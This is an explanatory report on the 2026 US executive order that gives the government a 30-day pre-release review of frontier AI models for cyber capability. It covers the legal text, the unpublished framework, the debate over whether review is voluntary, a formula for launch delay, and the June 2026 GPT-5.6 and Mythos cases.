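# Government Review of Frontier AI Models Before Release: Its Effect on Launch Dates and How to Schedule It Alongside Other Testing

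## What government review before release consists of

In a government review before release, a state body examines a frontier AI model before its developer offers it to customers. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their day. In the United States, review is now based mainly on Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, a developer can give the federal government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days, chiefly so that officials can assess its cyber capabilities (roughly, how well it finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems). Participation is formally voluntary. The working rules are in a separate framework, which the White House completed in early August 2026 and has kept private. Outsiders therefore know the scheme only from the text of the order and from what people at the White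 House briefings told reporters.

### Where review falls in a launch

A launch begins with training, which produces a series of working versions of the model. The developer eventually freezes one as the release candidate, the version it intends to ship. Testing usually starts before the freeze and continues after it. Staff measure what the model can do, and red-teamers, who may be people or programs, try to make it behave harmfully or get past its safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can do with the model. The developer may then run a limited preview for a small group of vetted users before general release, when ordinary customers can use the model.

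Previews vary a good deal. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 after a preview for selected partners (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). In spring 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for fear that hackers would use it to attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic shared the model with the US government and a small number of technology companies and financial institutions, according to Kahn (2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

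Government evaluators can take part at almost any of these stages. Under the order, a developer can ask officials during development whether a model falls within the scheme. The period of access, or review window, comes later and ends when the first outside partners receive the model. Separate testing agreements with the Commerce Department also allow evaluation after general release.

Whether the review window delays a launch depends on what else has to happen first. The critical path is the chain of tasks that sets the earliest possible launch date, so lengthening any task on it delays the launch. Slack is the number of days a task can overrun before it delays the launch. The added delay from review is the launch date with review minus the launch date without it. A 30-day window can add 30 days of delay, none, or more than 30 if reviewers find a problem that takes weeks to fix.

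### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) contains all the review provisions. In it, Trump gave three officials 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the White House Chief of Staff, acting through the National Cyber Director; the president's assistant for science and technology; and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

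Clause (a) requires officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director designates these models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and others from the Department of War. The clause doesn't mention biological weapons, persuasion or any other hazard outside cyber. It also gives no computing-power figure or list of tasks that would let a company work out whether its model is covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so sharing is at their discretion. One remedy, which Tech Policy Press published among its questions about the scheme,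 is to keep the cyber benchmark classified but add a public screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether to expect review.

Clause (b) provides for the voluntary framework, which the officials were to design with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model before the general public. The stated purpose of giving partners early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so hospitals, banks and utilities are plausible candidates, though the clause names none.

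The order's provision on access sets the timing, which much of the press has misreported. The government may have the model for "up to 30 days" before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get access. Fortune (2026), reporting on the day of the signing, described vetting for up to a month before public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also counted the days back from public release, and treated them as the period for submitting a model rather than the period for which the government has it. The Congressional Research Service correctly gives the endpoint as the planned release to other trusted partners.

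If a developer releases a model to everyone at once, the review window opens on the same date under both readings. If there is a limited preview first, the dates differ by the length of the preview. Suppose a company plans a three-week preview for trusted partners from 9 November and general release on 30 November. Under the press reading, a full 30-day window opens on 31 October, and the government and the partners test the model at the same time for three weeks. Under the wording of the order, the window opens on 10 October and ends before any partner has the model, so a launch team that followed the press reading would hand the model over three weeks late.

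The provision limits the window to 30 days but sets no minimum, and it gives officials no procedure for extending it. It also sets no pass mark and does not require the developer to wait for a result. The window is counted back from a date the developer plans. However, section 5 of the order rules out any enforceable right against the government, so a company whose review ran to day 45 could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

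The White House cites clause (c) when critics accuse it of licensing AI. Under the clause, nothing in section 3 shall be construed to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from treating section 3 as authority to require permits, but it does not ban licensing or limit any powers they hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

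### From the 2024 agreements to the signed order

Federal testing of unreleased models predates the order. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

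On 5 May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports, citing a Commerce spokesperson, that the two older agreements continued under updated memoranda. NIST announced no fixed review window in 2024 or 2026, and the idea of one came with the executive order.

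The order was prompted by Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was unusually good at hacking. By May officials had a draft under which the NSA would run classified evaluations and the Treasury would set up information sharing between AI companies and the defenders of critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. A former federal official told CyberScoop that companies had done much of the explaining and guiding in earlier tests, and that the government now felt ready to examine a model on its own. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep doing the testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn summarises.

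Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Kahn attributes the reversal to late lobbying by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, and by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the plan. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* repeats another explanation, from Politico, that too few chief executives could attend.

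Gizmodo also printed the whole draft, and section 3 differs very little from the version Trump signed twelve days later. The window was shortened from up to 90 days to up to 30, and in both versions it ends when the model is released to trusted partners. The final text also names the Commerce Secretary, whereas the draft went straight to the NIST director. Any gain for Commerce was small, because the NSA director kept the power to designate models and neither version mentions CAISI. The clause against mandatory licensing is identical in both.

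### The August framework

The framework was due by 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that, according to a White House official, it was complete by the deadline and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August staff went through it with companies in Washington. Forlini's sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had no plan to publish the framework. The order does not require publication. However, it requires only the benchmarking process to be classified, and the official who spoke to Axios implied that the framework itself was not classified.

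Most of what is publicly known about the framework's content comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which calls for caution because it relies on anonymous people briefed at those meetings and the document itself is not public. According to *Scoop*, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. The framework excludes open models, whose files the developer publishes for anyone to download and run, and does not restrict them after release.

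If the account is accurate, the framework departs from Trump's order in at least one respect, by excluding open models. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models and applies based on cyber capability alone. Excluding open models is an odd choice on security grounds, since a developer cannot recall files that others have already copied. The choice may have more to do with who would have objected. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, so they had little say in any case.

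The same sources said that various administration officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge, and that people working with the models during the window would face access limits and logging. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to public release. Because the window must close before the limited preview and should open with a model near the release candidate, developers have less room to start early than the 30-day length suggests.

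Nobody outside the process knows who qualifies as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government can. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government set up in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced models, gets access before launch (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*). If the US government counts it as a trusted partner, then under a strict reading of the order British testing could begin only after the American window closes; otherwise the two can presumably run at the same time. Axios asked the British government about this in August and got no reply, and on 13 October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved.

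Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". In September, a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. CBS News on 10 September and Conner a month later both described it as unreleased, and no report of its publication had appeared by early December 2026.

### Testing, requests and orders

Journalists and officials use "review" for three things that affect a launch date differently. In testing by agreement, a developer lets evaluators use the model, under a memorandum with CAISI or under the August framework, and keeps control of the date. In a request to stage a release, officials ask the developer to start with a small group of users. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to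 do this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The third is a legal order, which the developer must obey. The Commerce Department issued one on 12 June that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and in effect forced the company to withdraw them.

| | Testing by agreement | Request to stage a release | Legal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | CAISI memorandum or August framework | The request itself | Export controls |
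| What the developer does | Gives evaluators access | Begins with a limited preview | Cuts off users |
| Can it refuse? | Yes | Formally, yes | No |
| Effect on general release | None, if testing fits into the schedule | Moves it back by the length of the preview, if none was planned | Stops it until officials lift the order |

Both June interventions came before the framework existed, and neither was a 30-day review under section 3, so they aren't proof that the review window delays launches. The kinds of government action can overlap in practice, since officials may test a model during a preview they requested, as they did with GPT-5.6. For any reported delay, it still helps to identify which of the three kinds of action the government was using.

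### Whether the scheme is voluntary

On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. A White House official objected to the wording, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. The official cited the order as barring mandatory licensing, but clause (c), as noted above, is somewhat weaker than that.

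The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest opposing case. The left-leaning think tank concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market ten days after Trump had promised not to license AI. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had planned an open launch, accepted a limited preview at the government's request. The think tank argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every later developer, so a company that agrees to a request is not agreeing freely. It also warns that, without public rules, a president could hold back one company's model and allow a rival's.

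The charge has also come from the centre-right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in all but name and cited the same two events as confirmation. Sacks had told Trump in May that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing, according to the Politico story that Kahn cites. But Just Security published a legal analysis arguing that the government could not impose a real permitting scheme without a statute, that the order invokes none, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

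The White House is right that no official has power under the order to forbid a launch, but its denial doesn't address the critics' main concern, which is what happens to a company that refuses review. On that question, the critics rely on inference. The Center for American Progress is "certain" that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment, which is very likely true, but it offers no evidence that this decided the matter. OpenAI said that a short preview was the best route to wide availability within weeks, and that it did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default", as Fortune (2026) reported on 26 June. A developer that declined review and then launched on its own date, with or without reprisal, would be much better evidence, but neither side cites one. For planning, it seems sensible to treat the 30-day window as legally optional but risky to refuse.

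### Bills that would make review compulsory

As of early December 2026, Congress had not made government review before release compulsory. The Congressional Research Service's July briefing lists one bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356). Such a requirement would not necessarily involve giving the model to the government. The briefing also mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which includes transparency rules and security testing for frontier models. According to Tech Policy Press, the draft also includes independent audits.

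The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) looks like the most active bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill in November and might proceed without her Republican co-author. The changes described in the roundup would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audits where AI systems help to build new models, but they do not include a mandatory review window. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, which would go further than anything in the executive order.

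Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027, so the prospects of all these bills may change soon. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. But the state-level campaign promises they mention concern data centres and digital surveillance, and they identify no state bill for review before release.

The White House has also been pursuing a voluntary accord, separate from the August framework, with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December it announced that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines apply to the companies' internal controls and do not change the 30-day window or require anyone to submit a model before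 launch.

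## The argument that a fixed window delays releases, and how to test it

Before the order existed, critics said that review would slow launches. The Washington Times (2026) reports that when Trump called off the May signing, he said the text "could have been a blocker". Sacks had told him that voluntary vetting would slow companies' releases and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory, according to the Politico story that Kahn relays. Both men were talking about the draft with a 90-day window. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) also discusses that draft and states the complaint simply: a lab that takes part ships later than one that doesn't.

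Sacks, the best-known critic of the draft, changed his mind when the review window was cut from 90 days to 30. On the day of the signing he called the cut a "game changer" that let labs comply "without delaying new model releases", as quoted in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). He is right only about companies that still have at least 30 days of other work to do when officials receive the model.

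### How quickly a leading model is overtaken

A month's delay matters more in AI than in most industries because companies release new models so often. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed to a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. At that average rate of one every 15 days, about two new models would come out during another model's 30-day window.

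A count of releases overstates how often the lead changes, since many new models don't beat the best one available. But leads do seem short. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by 22 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and UK AISI that Kahn cites. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) claimed that its next model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while producing about a third as much text. The last comparison is OpenAI's own, but when a lead shrinks this much in under three months, a developer has little room to wait a month.

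How much a developer loses by waiting depends on whether its rivals must wait too. Suppose a model would be the best on the market for 60 days, until a rival launches. If review delays the model by 30 days and the rival launches on time, the model leads for only 30 days and loses half of its best selling period. If review delays both by 30 days, the model still leads for 60. Developers that go through review therefore lose ground mainly to companies that skip it.

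Sacks also argued that few releases would need review. He said that participants in discussions he attended had agreed to apply the order only to models with a meaningful step up in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not to incremental versions such as the move from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026)). The order contains no such wording, and the threshold is classified. Version numbers are also a poor guide. GPT-5.6 sounds incremental, but OpenAI described it as a step change in capabilities, and officials asked the company to stage its release.

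If the threshold turns out to be low, reviewers may run short of time. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff to handle every model that might queue up under the 90-day draft, and Chilson's count supports that doubt. With six releases every 90 days, a 90-day window would put six models in review at any one time, and a 30-day window would put an average of two. An office that could examine only one model at a time would still fall behind with the 30-day window, finishing three every 90 days while six arrived. Because the order limits the period of access and not the hours of testing, a backlog would either shorten each examination or lead officials to ask for more time.

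### Customers and defenders who have to wait

OpenAI complained that the preview officials had requested for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It was not objecting to the 30-day window. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers", according to a Reuters report that TechCentral carried. He also told employees that the company did not consider a government-curated access list sustainable in the long term (Quartz (2026)).

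OpenAI has also asked for more federal oversight of other kinds. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), published the day after the signing, proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. In September, the company's head of global affairs called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. One can reasonably cite OpenAI as an opponent of government control over who gets a model, but not of review before release in general.

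Law firms have warned business customers more directly. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues describe the window as a new dependency risk for companies that rely on frontier models without building them. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues tell customers to prepare for possible delays. Both firms were advising on what could happen, without a completed review to draw on.

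TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* suggested that many businesses would accept a modest delay in return for better security, and a security executive interviewed for the article thought a federal review could help a vendor win customers' trust. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that large companies may put off using the newest models if they can't tell how risky those models are. If they are right, a review could delay a model's launch and still lead some customers to adopt it sooner. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

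Supporters of review say it helps defenders because early access gives the government time to find weaknesses and warn the people who can fix them. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported that officials wanted the Pentagon to have time to study models with strong hacking skills, secure its own systems and alert other organisations. The Congressional Research Service agrees that a review window may allow earlier detection of vulnerabilities. It also warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks, whereas the industry complains that it is too long.

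OpenAI and the supporters of review can both be right about defenders. During the window, only the government has the model. A hospital's security team can't use it to search the hospital's software until the hospital becomes a trusted partner or the model goes on general release. But the hospital may get a warning or a patch sooner, perhaps through the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order told the Treasury to set up. An earlier warning doesn't require a later launch. If officials receive a model 30 days before it would have launched anyway, defenders get up to 30 days' notice.

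### Rivals outside the scheme

The most political version of the argument concerns China. About a week after the signing, Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was attacking proposals to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and he still supported the 30-day window. By his figures, though, a full month of added delay would use up a ninth to a sixth of the American lead, measured by when the public can use each country's models. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) argues that the window itself gives China more time to steal from American companies and overtake them.

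If review adds 30 days to every launch and the company keeps developing in the meantime, its tenth model is 30 days late, not 300. Critics often talk as if these delays add up. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention the "compounding cost" of slowing American development when they describe an opposing view that they don't hold. The delay compounds only if waiting for one model slows work on the next, which could happen if the company needs the revenue or user feedback, or if its engineers need the model as a tool. The window also sets the country back less militarily than commercially, since the government has the model before any customer does.

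Open models, which the August framework reportedly leaves out, are a stronger example of unequal treatment. A closed model's developer could spend a month in the window while a competitor published an open model with similar abilities. This would hurt American companies whether the competitor was Chinese or American.

Some American developers of closed models may also stay out. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that companies not briefed on the framework might not opt in because they don't know enough about it. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners. A company has to weigh these possible disadvantages against the days it expects to save by staying out.

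Trade groups have given the delay argument only limited support. TechTarget reported that Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the order's voluntary and phased approach. NetChoice, another trade group, has said that a month of regulatory hesitation can lead to a decade of lost progress, but it said so in a statement welcoming a programme to promote AI exports. In May, Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that technology companies broadly supported testing and guardrails. Some companies did ask for a window of 14 days instead of 90, according to a CNN report cited by ITPro, which suggests that they expected each extra day of review to hurt them.

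### Why "up to 30 days" may become 30

The order sets no minimum review time, so officials could finish with a model in a week. The order's defenders can therefore fairly say that critics treat the longest possible review as the normal one.

There are still reasons to expect reviews to use most of the 30 days. Nobody promises a developer a shorter review, so a careful planner has to reserve the full period. Levi and colleagues recommend roughly this, advising developers to consider allowing for an access period of up to 30 days. Companies also plan launches months ahead and coordinate them with product releases and customer deployments, as TechTarget points out. If a company has scheduled its launch for day 30 and officials finish on day 12, it may not be able to launch any earlier. The maximum then becomes the usual wait because of the company's schedule, even if the reviewers are quick.

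De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle but wants published thresholds and bounded timelines. She says the informal process that ran for the eight weeks before the framework was due had no defined timelines. The 30-day limit improves on that, and a published record of how long each review took would be better still. A developer who knew that most reviews ended within two weeks could plan for two weeks and keep the rest of the 30 days as a reserve.

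The usual reply to this argument is that developers are already testing their models at that stage. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, notes that most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. It therefore predicts that the order will mainly extend an existing practice to more agencies. This helps explain why review might add little delay, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a model that is still in testing may be only a week from launch.

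### People who want releases to slow down

Some people in the industry would count a delay as a benefit. The Blaze reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the government to "deliberately pace" AI development because of the security risks. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress.

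For someone with this view, the 30-day window is a weak tool. It can delay a model's release to customers, giving institutions time to repair their systems, but it does not stop a company from training the next model, which is what the letter's signatories want to slow. If the window fits entirely within the company's existing testing period, it doesn't delay the release either.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic's June proposal would set up a testing regime, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release. Under Anthropic's plan, the length of the delay would depend on test results, and a dangerous model might wait indefinitely. The present order instead sets the same maximum window for every covered model that a developer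 submits, whatever the reviewers find.

Frazier and Rozenshtein take a position between the two camps. They accept that even the 90-day draft would have delayed participating labs, but they think the delay would have been worthwhile because the cyber threats are so serious. Whether a delay happened is a factual question that can be answered separately from whether it was worthwhile.

### A formula for the added delay

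The factual question comes down to three numbers, all counted from the same starting day:

- *s* is the day on which the review opens;
- *r* is the number of days it lasts;
- *T* is the day on which all other work needed for the launch ends.

Without review, the company can launch on day T. With review, it has to wait for whichever finishes later, the review (on day s + r) or the other work (on day T). The difference between the two launch dates is the added delay:

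**added delay = max(0, s + r − T)**

The "max" means the answer is zero whenever the review ends first. "Launch" here means the first release to anyone outside the company and the government. Under the order, this is normally the release to trusted partners.

Three plans show how much the result can vary. The table also includes the 14 days some companies reportedly asked for and the 90 days in the May draft.

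| Plan | s | T | Added delay, r = 14 | Added delay, r = 30 | Added delay, r = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early review, long testing | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Review after all testing | 35 | 35 | 14 | 30 | 90 |
| Early review, short testing | 0 | 14 | 0 | 16 | 76 |

A 30-day government review doesn't delay a release if the company opens it on day 0 and needs 35 days for its other work, because the review ends five days before that work does. If the same company finishes all its other tests before opening the review, the release comes 30 days later, solely because of the order of the work.

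The review delays release by its own length minus the amount of other work left when it opens (T − s), or by zero if the result is negative. The work left is 35 days in the plan with early review and long testing, 14 days in the plan with short testing, and zero when review comes last. Under the 90-day draft, a company would have needed at least 90 days of work left to avoid any delay, so Sacks could reasonably change his mind when the number of days changed.

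Getting 30 days of overlap can be hard, since much of the testing may be over by the time a company has the near-final version that officials reportedly want. OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's protections and strengthening those protections. Only the weeks after the model was near its final form would have counted towards the overlap, and OpenAI doesn't say how many there were.

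### Faster testing makes the same window cost more

Suppose a company opens a 30-day review on day 0 and its own testing takes 35 days. It then buys better tools and cuts its testing to 30 days. The launch moves from day 35 to day 30, and the review still adds no delay. If the company cuts its testing further, to 14 days, the launch stays on day 30 because the review runs until then. The company has saved 21 days of testing in all but launches only five days earlier. The other 16 days now appear as delay added by the review.

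Once the review is the last task to finish, each day that a company saves elsewhere adds a day to the delay caused by the review. Companies are trying to speed up their other work. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on Nvidia A100 processors, for automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6, and says that this shortened the time between finding a vulnerability and fixing it. If testing keeps getting faster and the review window stays at 30 days, a window that causes no delay this year could delay a release by two weeks next year without any change in policy.

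A fixed window could delay a large developer more than a small one. A large company may finish its own tests sooner, which brings T forward and increases the delay from the window, while a small developer with slow tests might lose no days at all. However, a security executive told TechTarget that established companies could absorb review more easily, because they have more resources and more mature security programmes. They can certainly spare people to deal with officials early on, which keeps s low, whereas a small developer may struggle to find the staff.

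### Delays that the formula misses

The formula assumes that reviewers find nothing that needs fixing. Suppose that on day 30 of the company's 35 days of testing, officials report a flaw that takes 12 days to repair and retest. The launch moves to day 42, seven days later than planned. Whether the review caused this delay depends on what would have happened without it. If the company's own staff would have found the same flaw on day 35, the repair would have finished on day 47, so the review brought a safe launch forward by five days. If nobody would have found the flaw before launch, the review delayed the launch by seven days and kept a flawed product off the market.

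A second possible delay comes from the release to trusted partners that follows the review. It adds no delay for the many companies that run such a preview anyway. If a company would otherwise have released its model to everyone at once, ordinary customers wait longer by the full length of the preview. A two-week preview would then delay general release by 14 days even for the company with 35 days of testing, for which the formula gives zero. OpenAI objected to this kind of delay in June, and it can be longer than the review itself because the order doesn't limit the length of the preview.

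The reported access limits during the window could also delay a launch, since The Blaze interprets them as covering the company's own employees. It isn't clear how strict the limits are. If engineers had to wait until the window closed to do 10 days of the remaining tests, the company that needed 35 days in total would launch on day 40, five days late. Strict limits could also slow work on the next model if staff rely on the new one to write code or run experiments. The delays would then compound, as critics fear. The strictness of the limits is probably the most important point for a developer to settle with officials before handing anything over.

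### What an announced launch date can prove

The formula is hard to apply to a real launch because T, the date on which the company would have been ready without the review, has to be estimated. The company knows only when the review opened and closed. Journalists often use the announced launch date instead, which can be earlier or later than T.

Suppose a company announces a launch for 1 December, but its engineers are still working on the safeguards until 12 December and the model comes out on 14 December, the day its review ends. The launch is 13 days late, but the review added only two of those days. Now suppose another company could have been ready on 1 December but knew about the review, announced 14 December and launched on time. The review added 13 days, but nobody reports a delay.

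Announced dates are also often vague. On 26 June, OpenAI promised general availability of GPT-5.6 only "in the coming weeks". Companies choose dates for commercial reasons too, such as a rival's launch or a conference, so a date can move without any change in testing. And a company that has missed its date has a motive to blame the government.

Internal records are better evidence. The most useful are the dates when officials received the model, when their access ended and when the company finished each of its other tasks. Even these can hide a delay, because people work more slowly when they have no reason to hurry. A team that could have finished its tests in 14 days may take 30 if it knows that the launch can't happen before day 30. T would then be recorded as 30 days and the added delay as zero, when the true delay is 16 days. A schedule that the company wrote before it expected a review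 avoids this problem, though it may have been too optimistic.

Whether review delays a launch also depends on what would happen without it. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that scrapping a formal process would not keep the government out of launches, because officials would still seek access through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case. A company might then have no fixed window but a greater risk of a sudden request or order. The 30-day window might save time compared with unplanned interventions, but compared with no government intervention at all, it can only add time, except where it brings repairs forward. Anyone who claims that review delayed a launch should therefore say which comparison they mean and when the rest of the work was finished.

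## Two releases the US government held back in June 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is one of the few models for which a company has said publicly when it would have launched without government involvement. On 26 June 2026, Sam Altman announced on X that the model was starting in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). OpenAI released it generally 13 days later, on 9 July. Earlier in June, a Commerce Department order had led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after launching them. The August framework did not yet exist, so neither company had a settled procedure to follow.

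### How OpenAI's open launch became a preview

OpenAI had told the government about GPT-5.6 well before the launch. A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models on 12 June, and that the White House had been able to preview the new model's abilities. OpenAI likewise says it previewed "our plans and the models' capabilities". Neither account makes clear whether officials could run their own tests at this stage or only saw results and demonstrations, in which case all of their testing still lay ahead.

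On Monday 22 June OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, and met little resistance. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the model rivalled Mythos and scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Two days later GPT-5.6 was in difficulty. Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Capability alone can't explain why officials treated the two models differently. They may have worried more about how widely each would be available, since OpenAI presented the cyber model as part of its work with security companies and researchers, while GPT-5.6 was meant for everyone.

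Altman told staff at a question-and-answer session on Wednesday 24 June that the government had asked for a staged release, and that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. The request came from the White House's cyber and science offices. Altman also spoke that day to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* gives a harsher version, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model until agencies had approved it. Both versions rest on unnamed sources. If the harsher one is accurate, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an instruction, even though the White House later said that companies decide for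 themselves.

In a memo on Thursday, Altman told staff he hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. The preview opened on Friday.

### Who got into the preview

The number of partners is uncertain. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 had access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the total for the whole preview at around 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI also offered the models through its own programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, so if Bloomberg counted only Bedrock customers, the total may have been higher. OpenAI did not name the partners.

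WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent officials a list of proposed customers and got feedback on it, and that executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House approved the names. OpenAI's public post says only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which sounds as if it was just keeping officials informed. But Altman wrote in his memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman also complained in public about the government picking the customers, which he would have had no reason to do if officials were only being informed.

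OpenAI planned to admit more customers the following week, including some abroad. By 8 July it was expanding preview access globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. So some customers waited less than 13 days, and the first partners did not wait at all.

### What happened during the 13 days

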